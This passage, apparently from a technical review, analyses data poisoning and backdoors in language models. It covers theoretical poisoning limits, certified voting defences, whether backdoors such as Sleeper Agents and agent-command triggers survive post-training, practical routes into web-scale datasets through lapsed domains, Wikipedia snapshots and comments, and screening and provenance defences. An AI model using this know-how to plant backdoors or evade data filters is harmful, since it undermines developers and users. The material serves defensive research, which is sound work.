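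These limits are of little use for predicting backdoors because they concern error averaged over ordinary inputs. Kearns and Li point out that a learner can ignore extremely rare examples, which add negligible error. In the largest corpus of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Treating that fraction as ε gives a floor of less than two errors per million inputs. If the trigger appears in fewer inputs than that, a model could fail on every input containing it and still have an average error below the floor. The law that Halder and colleagues fitted is also of little use for predicting backdoors, because it describes performance on clean text.

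### Attacks on one chosen input

Later theorists studied attackers who choose one input in advance and want the learner to get it wrong. This is closer to a backdoor, since the chosen input can be a prompt that contains the trigger.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, found that the effect of poisoning depends on how fast the number of poisoned examples grows. If it grows more slowly than the dataset, any task learnable from clean data remains learnable, and the error under attack can approach zero. This includes the case where the number of poisoned examples stays fixed.

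One of their proofs uses a very simple defence, which trains on a small random sample and ignores everything else. The sample size is the square root of N divided by the number of poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples in a million, the learner draws 100 examples, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 1%. If the dataset grows to 100 million with the same 100 poisoned examples, the learner can draw 1,000, and the chance falls to 0.1%. More clean data therefore gives the learner both a larger sample and a safer one. (This works only if the attacker can't predict the sample.)

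If the attacker instead controls a fixed share of the data, however small, the error can approach 100%. Gao and colleagues prove this for learners that separate two classes with a plane. In their example, the inputs lie on two parallel circles, one per class. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the chosen input and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A plane tilted about 45 degrees from the one that separates the circles then fits the poisoned data perfectly and misclassifies the chosen input. An error near 100% means that the attacker could get almost any single input misclassified, not that one poisoned dataset makes every answer wrong.

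Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, seem to contradict this. They proved that when some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error under a targeted attack is of the order of

d · ε

where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. For the planes in that example d is only 3, so a small ε should give a small error. Both results hold because they concern different learners. The proof by Gao and colleagues applies to learners whose error on clean data falls well below the poison rate. Such a learner fits detail so fine that it also fits the flipped arc. A learner that settles for a coarser fit makes more mistakes on clean data but resists the attack.

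If the number of poisoned examples is fixed, ε shrinks as N grows, and so does the error of the best learner. To cause the same error in a dataset ten times larger, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples. But a neural network with billions of parameters probably has a VC dimension in the billions too, so d·ε is far above 1 even at the tiny poison rates of pretraining, and the formula gives no guarantee.

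The assumption that some rule fits perfectly also fails for language, since a prompt can have many reasonable continuations. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that without this assumption the attack can add an error of about √(d·ε), and that more data doesn't remove it if ε stays the same. The learner also has to make some random choices to keep the added error this low.

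Suppose, for example, that a learner must predict the next toss of a fair coin and always picks the side that came up more often in training. In 10,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so an attacker who knows the next toss can reverse the majority by changing about 50. In a million tosses, they differ by about 1,000, so the attacker must change about 500. With 100 times as much data, the attacker needs only 10 times as much poison, which corresponds to a dilution exponent of 0.5. A learner that shifts its odds gradually as the count changes, instead of switching at the halfway point, is much harder to manipulate.

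### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a more specific limit. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict a given input reliably. They conjecture that with N training examples, no learner can tolerate more than the order of

N / n

poisoned examples. Beyond that, an attack exists that makes the learner no better than a random guess on that input. If 1,000 clean examples are enough to learn a task, a dataset of 100,000 could tolerate poisoned examples numbering in the hundreds at best, and a dataset of a million about ten times as many. The reasoning is that a random group of n examples will usually contain some poison once more than one example in n is poisoned.

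The conjecture assumes a strong attacker, who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both add and remove examples. It also leaves out learners that ignore their data, such as one that always answers "cat". N/n gives only the limit's order of magnitude, so the true limit could be several times higher or lower.

Wang, Levine and Feizi give proofs for three simplified tasks. In the first, the learner memorises unrelated answers to equally common questions. With 10,000 questions, it needs about 10,000 examples to have a good chance of seeing any particular one. The attacker only has to corrupt the examples of that question, which make up one in 10,000 of the total. Shan and colleagues found much the same in image generators, where the poison had to compete only with images of the same subject. In the second task, the learner matches groups of inputs to their names, and needs more examples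 as the number of groups rises. In the third, it tells apart classes whose members form overlapping bell-shaped clouds.

For the overlapping clouds, the proof gives only a minimum for n, so it doesn't fully establish the N/n limit. This reference's own calculation suggests that the limit can be too low when clean examples disagree. Suppose 51% of clean examples give one answer and 49% the other. A learner needs about 10,000 examples to identify the majority with 98% confidence, so for a million examples N/n is 100. But in a majority vote over all million examples, the majority answer leads by about 20,000, and an attacker would have to add roughly that many examples to overturn it. The conjecture is therefore more believable for tasks with consistent answers. In both calculations, though, the best learner's tolerance is proportional to N.

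### Voting among models trained on separate data

A practical defence can come close to the conjectured limit. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi describe a method that divides the training data into separate shares, trains one model on each, and returns the models' most common answer. A fixed formula called a hash function assigns each example to a share based only on its content, so adding an example doesn't move any others. One poisoned example can therefore change at most one model's answer.

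Suppose a developer divides 100,000 examples into 100 shares of 1,000, trains one model on each share, and takes the majority vote. On some input, 80 models answer "safe" and 20 answer "unsafe". Each added example enters only one share, so it can switch at most one vote. After 29 switches the vote is still 51 to 49 for "safe", so no set of 29 added examples can change the answer. Such a guarantee is called a certificate. If the dataset grows to a million, the developer can train 1,000 models on 1,000 examples each, and the same 80–20 split withstands 299 added examples. Even a unanimous vote can't withstand more poisoned examples than half the number of models. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

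The method works only if the task can be learned from a small share of the data, as the conjecture predicts. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits, which are easy to classify, and on the harder photographs of CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed with half of the test images still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Dataset | Models (images for each) | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
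|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 60,000 images | 1,200 (50) | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits, 60,000 images | 3,000 (20) | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 (1,000) | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 250 (200) | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 1,000 (50) | 23% | 45% | None |

The two datasets are nearly the same size, but the vote tolerated about fifty times as many changes on the digits as on the photographs. For the photographs, using more models made the guarantee worse, because each model had too little data to classify images reliably. An ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 usually exceeds 90% accuracy, so even the best of these votes was about 20 points less accurate.

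Wang, Levine and Feizi then trained the models on varied copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half as much data, which allowed twice as many models and roughly doubled the number of changes tolerated. On a dataset of traffic signs, the number of changes tolerated more than tripled. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantees by using each example to train several models in a controlled pattern.

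### Why the experiments do not contradict the theory

The theory describes the most poison that the best possible learner could withstand. Ordinary training produces a single model that learns from every example, including the poisoned ones, so nothing ensures that its tolerance grows with the dataset. Souly and colleagues found a nearly constant threshold by testing ordinary training against particular attacks, and a stronger attack might need fewer examples. The best learner's limit rises with the size of the dataset while the observed threshold stays nearly constant, so the gap between them widens as datasets grow. Similarly, the number of corrupted values that a median can withstand grows with the dataset, while a single corrupted value can shift an average by any amount.

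A model that learns from fewer examples lowers n, which raises the limit for a well-defended learner. But in ordinary training, such a model may also learn the backdoor from fewer poisoned examples. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found in experiments that more accurate methods, such as convolutional neural networks, were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning than simpler ones.

If the count rule holds, separating the data should work better than the certificates guarantee. The certificates assume that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model, but GPT-3.5 needed at least 50 to learn to answer in German, even when it was fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. With 100 models trained on 1,000 examples each, an attacker would have to plant the backdoor in at least 51 of them, which would take about 2,550 poisoned examples. A single model trained on all 100,000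 examples needed between 50 and 90. Nobody has tested this calculation, which assumes that every model has the same threshold.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) poisoned 10% of a preference dataset with an attack from PoisonBench that makes a model mention a chosen target. In the most vulnerable case, a single model mentioned the target 49% of the time, while a vote among 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the data, did so 6% of the time. Each of the 20 had about the same proportion of poison as the single model but only a twentieth as many poisoned examples, so the count rule would predict this drop. However, a majority vote also suppresses any word that fewer than half of the models choose, so the result doesn't prove the rule.

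### What stops developers from using this on large language models

The main obstacle is that each model can learn from only a small part of the data. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer needs about 500 models, even if all the models agree. Dividing Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens among 500 models leaves 30 billion tokens each, which is the compute-optimal amount for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Running all 500 would take about as much computation per token as running one model with 750 billion parameters, but the answers would be closer in quality to those of a single small model.

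Total training time doesn't have to rise, since the developer still uses each example in only one model. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained 16 narrow image classifiers in 2.9 hours, against 5.3 hours for one full-sized network, but classifying the test images took up to eight times as long. They also found that N/n, the dataset size divided by the number of examples the task requires, is a practical guide to how many models a developer can use without losing accuracy.

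Language models have no obvious value of n, because their loss keeps falling as they train on more text. If a developer wants the quality that only the full corpus can provide, n is in effect equal to N, and N/n is 1. Enlarging the corpus doesn't help if the developer uses the extra text to reach a higher standard, because n rises along with N. But the conjecture applies to each input separately, so it implies that a model can tolerate more poison when the behaviour is simple. A model probably needs much less text to learn not to write gibberish than to answer a difficult medical question.

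Open-ended text also makes voting harder. Two models can give equally good answers in different words, which splits the vote, and changing one word affects everything that follows. Ghitu and Wicker had their models vote on one token at a time. With 20 models, they could guarantee an average of about six tokens against one changed training example, but less than one token against nine. A weaker guarantee, that an attacker couldn't produce a particular harmful reply, covered 20 to 25 tokens against one change and 8 or 9 tokens against nine changes.

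The method works better when the model chooses from a limited set of answers. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing software tools evenly among 500 models. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a different tool. The models' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the models in turn on one graphics processor increased the time per reply from 0.3 to 150 seconds, but running them all in parallel would remove most of the delay.

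Wang and Feizi note that, in principle, these certificates also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't change the answer of a model trained on clean data. But Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems they leave open, and their guarantees apply only to poison in the fine-tuning data. All 500 of their models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could be present in all of them, and a vote would not remove it.

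## Does a backdoor planted by few documents survive later training?

The pretraining thresholds in earlier sections mostly describe base models, but most people use a model only after post-training. Souly and colleagues did not post-train any of their 72 models and say they have not assessed whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic safety training.

The one-weight toy model of a backdoor gives a rough idea of how post-training could change the count. When dilution is weak, the link between trigger and behaviour has a strength proportional to the number of poisoned documents. If post-training leaves a share s of that strength, the attacker needs

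N* (after post-training) = N* (before) / s

so a post-training process that halves the strength raises a threshold of 250 documents to 500. If s is the same for every model, the threshold is higher but scales as before. If larger models keep more of the link, the threshold falls as models grow, and if they keep less, it rises. A flat count at the end of pretraining could therefore turn into either trend by the time of release. (This is this reference's own reasoning, and real backdoors need not fade in proportion.)

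### Gibberish persisted, but jailbreaks did not

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist in a finished chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on the same 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on helpful and safe conversations, and finished with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely.

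The researchers tested four attacks in separate models, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens each time. Three of the four persisted through later training. One backdoor made the finished chatbot write gibberish, and in some models it did so on every prompt that contained the trigger. Another made the chatbot repeat the text of its prompt, which an attacker could use to steal confidential instructions. The third attack needed no trigger and made the model favor one product over another or treat a false claim as true, such as that one river is longer than another. The fourth was a jailbreak, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but it did not make the poisoned models consistently less safe than clean ones.

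In this study, an attack "persisted" if the poisoned model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, which is a weak standard. The gibberish backdoor met it easily. For the other two aims, the results show that some effect remained but not how much post-training had removed, because Zhang and colleagues could not score most of the attacks on base models.

Post-training may have removed the jailbreak because its data paired harmful requests with safe answers, which directly counteract the jailbreak. The data contained nothing that specifically discouraged gibberish after a rare trigger. However, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the jailbreak's trigger still affected the models, often making them produce incoherent text. They suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn to write a coherent harmful answer, in which case safety training had no working jailbreak to remove.

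For gibberish, they also lowered the poison rate in tenfold steps to 0.0001% of tokens. The backdoor clearly survived at 0.001%, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. In 100 billion tokens, 0.0001% is 100,000 poisoned tokens and 0.001% is 1 million, so the threshold after post-training was probably between those two numbers. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the threshold before post-training was between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents).

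These ranges overlap, so post-training may not have raised the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs, or it may have raised it by as much as about sixfold. The comparison is rough because the two teams wrote different poisoned documents and measured gibberish differently. Still, it suggests that 250 documents is not a wild underestimate for an attacker who wants only gibberish from a chatbot.

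### Training that contradicts the backdoor

Souly and colleagues simulated safety training on their other backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. Their corrective examples paired German questions with English answers, much as ordinary safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals. A developer could write such corrective examples without knowing the trigger, but would need some idea of the unwanted behaviour.

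The experiment started with two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned the backdoor, one from 90 poisoned examples and the other from 180, each in a training set of 10,000. Training them on 50 to 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor sharply, and 100 or more brought the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero. A hundred corrective examples did more against the backdoor than the tens of thousands of unrelated ones in the earlier experiments, but the corrective examples also had the advantage of coming last in training.

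Pythia lost the backdoor almost completely after training on 2,000 corrective examples. Souly and colleagues had first trained some copies on 52,000 general instruction-following examples, and the corrective training worked equally well with or without this step.

These results are encouraging for developers, but the test was easy. The corrective examples directly targeted the planted behaviour. Pythia had also learned the backdoor in a short burst of resumed pretraining, whereas a real attacker's documents would be scattered over the whole run. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service trains only a small set of parameters added to GPT-3.5, which would confine the backdoor to relatively few weights and perhaps make it easier to overwrite.

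The idea that later training mainly removes what it contradicts also helps explain conflicting results on DPO. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean DPO deactivated a jailbreak backdoor from an earlier fine-tuning stage. Hu and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to their backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. In their 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts before DPO and 91.3% after. Both teams took their DPO pairs from the same public collection, which trains models to prefer harmless answers. Those pairs directly contradict a jailbreak but have little to do with terminal commands.

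This explanation fits fine-tuning less well. About half of the main fine-tuning set that Hu and colleagues used, roughly 68,000 examples, consisted of ordinary terminal tasks with correct commands, and the model went through the set five times. These tasks were the same kind as in the attack but without the trigger, yet the backdoor was much more visible afterwards in the two larger models. The contrast effect that Clarke and colleagues found, in which clean examples that differ from the poison only in lacking the trigger can strengthen a backdoor, may have contributed.

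In other experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on similar tasks removed most of a backdoor's effect. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in finished models that work as software-engineering agents, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 clean records of successful work. The backdoor's success rate dropped from 100% to between 7% and 20%. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a broader comparison of agent backdoors planted by fine-tuning, found outcomes ranging from complete erasure to full persistence.

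One possible reason for the difference is when the poison was added. Zhan and colleagues added their backdoor to a finished model, while Hu and colleagues spread theirs throughout pretraining, so the model may have stored it in a form that fine-tuning disturbs less. But the amount of poison also differed greatly, and nobody has planted the same backdoor at both stages and then applied the same post-training.

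### Whether larger models keep more

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors persist better in larger models. As Souly and colleagues describe it, the study fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to show two kinds of backdoor behaviour, and both survived standard post-training. They survived best in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the methods tried against them, especially on smaller models.

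Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, using what Zhang and colleagues call large amounts of malicious data. The experiments therefore test how well a model retains a backdoor it has learned thoroughly. They do not measure how many documents an attacker would need to insert into a pretraining corpus, and a backdoor planted with barely enough documents might be more fragile.

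Hu and colleagues come closer to real conditions because they poisoned the pretraining data, and their post-training included fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used the same corpus for every model size in their main runs, so those runs can show an effect of model size but not whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or their proportion.

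The table gives their results at a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, after all post-training and averaged over three runs. Their headline success rate of about 92% is based on 32 attempts at each prompt, and the rate for a single attempt is much lower.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Stronger trigger, any of 32 attempts | Stronger trigger, single attempt | Weaker trigger, any of 32 attempts | Weaker trigger, single attempt |
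|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 167 | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59 | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 25 | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Both measures are legitimate, since an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success. But the trend looks very different under each. With the stronger trigger, success rises about sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest when any of 32 attempts counts, and about seventyfold for a single attempt. Neither measure can be converted into the other by assuming that every prompt is equally risky, because the attack evidently works most of the time on some prompts and rarely, if ever, on others. At a 50.9% chance per attempt, 32 attempts would almost always include a success, yet the largest model never produced the command on about 7% of the prompts.

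The increase with model size is probably real for the stronger trigger. The three runs of the largest model all scored between 88% and 97% on the more generous measure, and no run of the smallest exceeded 31%. Larger models could be learning the backdoor better or retaining it better, and the scores before post-training vary too much between runs for us to tell which. At that stage, one run of the largest model already scored 85% and another scored 1%.

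Other studies do not find the same trend:

- Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the backdoor that repeats the prompt, but saw no clear pattern for their other three aims.
- Zhan and colleagues found success rates after fine-tuning of 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters on each token, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.
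- Graf and colleagues, who planted brand preferences without a trigger, found that post-training removed more of the effect in larger models.

The last result is the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues found. A mild preference between two companies is very different from a backdoor, and ordinary conversations in post-training could easily disturb such a preference. But the disagreement makes it unsafe to assume that s always rises with model size. If s does rise for backdoors that trigger harmful actions, the number of documents needed for a backdoor to work after post-training would fall as models grow, even where the number needed for it to work before post-training is flat.

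### How many documents the percentages represent

A rate of 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens in these experiments, or roughly 500,000 documents of the length Hu and colleagues used, about 200 tokens each. Zhang and colleagues do not give a number of documents, so the table converts their rates using 1,680 tokens per document, the average in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. If the documents Zhang and colleagues used were shorter, there were more of them than the table shows. The conversions are this reference's own arithmetic.

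| Backdoor and model | Poison rate (share of tokens) | Poisoned documents | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 604 million to 7 billion parameters | 0.1% | about 60,000 | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Gibberish, same models | 0.001% | about 600 | Persisted |
| Gibberish, same models | 0.0001% | about 60 | No clear effect |
| Agent command, stronger trigger, 4 billion | 0.1% | about 500,000 | 92.7% |
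| Agent command, stronger trigger, 4 billion | 0.00005% | 250 | 0% |
| Agent command, weaker trigger, 4 billion | 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| Agent command, weaker trigger, 4 billion | 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| Agent command, weaker trigger, 4 billion | 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The percentages for the agent command count a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Those for the weaker trigger come from a single run at each rate, so the figure at 0.1% differs from the three-run average in the previous table.

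Hu and colleagues emphasise that the attack reached about 92% success at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and stayed above zero at 0.0005%, but these figures belong to different triggers. The weaker trigger's success fell from 20.0% at the higher rate to 1.4% at the lower one, or 14 prompts out of 1,000. On a single attempt, the model produced the attacker's command only 0.07% of the time, which makes this a much weaker backdoor than one that works half the time. The result is not an accident of the test, since the same model never produced the command when the trigger was missing, and unpoisoned models never produced it at all.

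The attack with 50,000 poisoned documents in the row above succeeded slightly less often than the one with 2,500, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. When success rates are this low, a single run can't show whether using twenty times as many poisoned documents helps.

The main runs never varied the amount of clean text, so they don't show whether the 92% result depends on the proportion of poisoned documents or their number. If it depends on the proportion, a rate of 0.1% in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's, would be about 75 million documents of this length. If it depends on the number, an attacker would still need only about 500,000, or fewer if larger models retain the backdoor better. Even 500,000 is two thousand times the 250 documents that were enough to make models produce gibberish.

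### Reinforcement learning and dormant backdoors

Reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoors that survived fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the stronger trigger worked on 91.3% of prompts before reinforcement learning and 92.7% after. In Zhan and colleagues' main test, the success rate changed by at most one percentage point in each of their three models. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, it rose from 6% to 12% in the largest model and stayed the same in the other two. One likely reason is that clean training tasks rarely or never contain the trigger, so the planted behaviour does not appear and cannot be penalised.

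Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a dormant backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to plant a behaviour that appeared in at most 0.2% of answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data then raised this to 40–98% on tasks like those in training and 13–30% on unfamiliar ones, because the behaviour earned a higher reward. The amplification failed when they had planted the behaviour more weakly.

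In the formula, s was far greater than 1, so a number of poisoned examples that looks too small before reinforcement learning may be enough after it. The result does not apply to backdoors that produce gibberish, because gibberish would earn no reward. It also has not yet been shown for poison in pretraining data, since Lai and colleagues planted theirs after pretraining.

### The missing measurement

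No study has yet measured how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs to survive full post-training in models of several sizes. Such a study would train larger models on larger corpora, put each model through full post-training, and then find the smallest number of poisoned documents that produces a stated level of attack success at each size.

Zhang and colleagues ran gibberish experiments that meet part of this description. They tried several poison rates at every model size, but used the same corpus throughout and no reinforcement learning. Their rates were also ten times apart. If every model's threshold lay between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens, the threshold could have risen or fallen almost tenfold as model size grew 11.6-fold, and the size exponent a could be anywhere from about −0.94 to 0.94. The dilution exponent b remains unknown because the amount of data never changed.

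Hu and colleagues also did additional runs in which the corpus grew with the model. These come closer to testing whether a backdoor survives later training, because the models went through all of post-training. But most of the success rates were at or near zero, and the rest were too erratic to give a threshold.

Hu and colleagues' main runs show that larger models need fewer poisoned documents when the corpus stays the same. Suppose the attacker wants the command to appear at least once in 32 attempts on half of the prompts. With the stronger trigger, the 600-million-parameter model needs more than 500,000 documents, the 1.7-billion one needs about that many, and the 4-billion one needs fewer. How many fewer is almost unknown, because Hu and colleagues did not test the stronger trigger on the largest model with any number of documents between 250, which did nothing, and 500,000, which nearly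 always worked.

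## What does a fixed count change for those who defend and evaluate models?

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, a larger corpus doesn't weaken the attack, and it gives attackers more places to plant those documents. It also makes the poison harder for defenders to find, because the same 250 documents make up a smaller share of the data.

### Reaching the web and reaching the training set

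*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could get poison into large datasets. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have lapsed, so a new owner could change what later users download. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000. Developers usually take Wikipedia's text from periodic snapshots, which can preserve a malicious edit even if moderators soon reverse it. Ignoring editing limits and bans, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way. They did not alter any data themselves, and they warned the maintainers.

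These shares mean very different things under the two rules. English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles at the time, so 6.5% is roughly 420,000. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining corpus, so those 420,000 articles would be about 0.004% of it. An attack that required 0.1% of the documents would need more than 20 times as many articles as the attacker could alter, while one that required 250 documents would need fewer than one in a thousand of the 420,000. Editing limits that make 420,000 changes implausible are also much less of an obstacle to 250.

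A change to a web page may not reach a model. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text posted in public comment sections would be lost before reaching one, working with saved copies of pages to avoid posting on real sites.

| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
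| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 186,000 attempts to get 250 comments into the corpus. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, at 1,680 per document. The gibberish experiments therefore don't show that 250 comments would be enough text to plant a backdoor.

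The last three filters remove 94.5% of the pages with injected comments, but they also remove 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments, so they aren't detecting the poison itself. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference, probably because every comment was on a different page. Ordinary curation therefore cuts the number of poisoned pages about eighteenfold, which an attacker could offset by posting eighteen times as much.

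### How much screening is enough?

Suppose 250 of the 260 million documents in a corpus are poisoned. Suppose also that a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones (its false-positive rate). The filter would leave two or three poisoned documents and discard about 260,000 clean ones. The figures in this subsection are this reference's own calculations.

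A developer could discard all 260,000 flagged documents and lose only 0.1% of the corpus, but would then never learn whether anyone had attacked. Reading them at a minute each would take one person roughly two years, and only about one in 1,050 would be poisoned. With 15 billion documents and the same 250 poisoned ones, the filter would flag 15 million clean documents, and only about one flagged document in 60,000 would be poisoned. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same difficulty in collections that a model consults while answering: when poison is rare, false alerts outnumber real ones unless the false-positive rate is extremely low.

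The filter may not need 99% recall. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents never planted the gibberish backdoor. To leave fewer than 100 of N poisoned documents, a filter needs

recall > 1 − 100/N

| Poisoned documents that reach the filter | Recall must exceed |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the corpus. Under the proportion rule it would, because a corpus ten times larger would raise the threshold from 100 documents to 1,000, and 250 would fail even without a filter. Under the count rule, a filter multiplies the number of documents an attacker must plant by the same factor at every scale. With 99% recall, that factor is 100. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because so little poison is enough. That holds against an attacker who can easily add more, but a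 mediocre filter might stop one who can place only 250 such documents.

Average recall can still mislead, because a filter tends to catch or miss similarly written documents together. A filter with 60% recall might catch every document in six attacks out of ten and none in the other four.

### What filters catch in practice

The best recent figures come close to 99% recall but not to a 0.1% false-positive rate. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for paired images and text, caught 98.4% of poisoned examples on average across 19 attack configurations and wrongly flagged 5.4% of clean ones. Three older filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. In the example above, a 5.4% false-positive rate would discard 14 million clean documents. Some developers might accept that loss, unless the filter tended to remove rare, valuable text.

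Filters have done much worse on poisoned text for fine-tuning. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags text with unusually high perplexity. With the cutoff set to flag 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in two others, while flagging at random would have caught 5%. The filter did worse than random because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text and so had lower perplexity.

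*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and tried three anomaly detectors and a language model judge. Most configurations found none of the poison, which resembled ordinary training examples on the same subject. The count was low, but the rate was about 2%, far above anything likely in pretraining. Knowing the attack may not be enough to stop it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that work on the data, including versions given the attack's exact method and target, and reports that poisoning can survive such defences. Clarke and colleagues also found that the same examples can be nearly harmless in one training set and plant a backdoor in another, which limits what checking examples in isolation can detect.

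Gibberish poison should be easier to remove than false claims. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text to make extra training data. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the signal of gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in another kind of poison. The 250-document result was for gibberish, so it concerns a type of poison that data processing is relatively likely to stop.

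### Checking where the data came from

Provenance checks verify where a document came from and whether it has changed, so they can work on poison that looks normal. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash with each address in an image dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so a downloader can reject any altered image. The maintainers of six datasets adopted the idea. Checking hashes completely stops the attack through lapsed domains, but it also rejects images that someone has merely resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

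One proposed defense for Wikipedia is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Moderators reverse 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and would reverse about 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the surviving edits to a fifth. That could well defeat an attack if success depends on the proportion of poisoned examples. But it would still leave 84,000 of 420,000 poisoned articles, so if success depends on the number, the delay would have to be combined with editing limits and bans to bring the total down to the hundreds.

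General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no trusted original and no moderators. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and flagging text that is new since the previous crawl. Removing all comments would block poisoning through comments, no matter how many an attacker posted, but it would also remove a lot of ordinary conversation.

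### Searching the finished model

A developer who has missed the poisoned examples in the training data can still look for the backdoor in the trained model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test how well this works. The defender in their tests has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model to compare it with.

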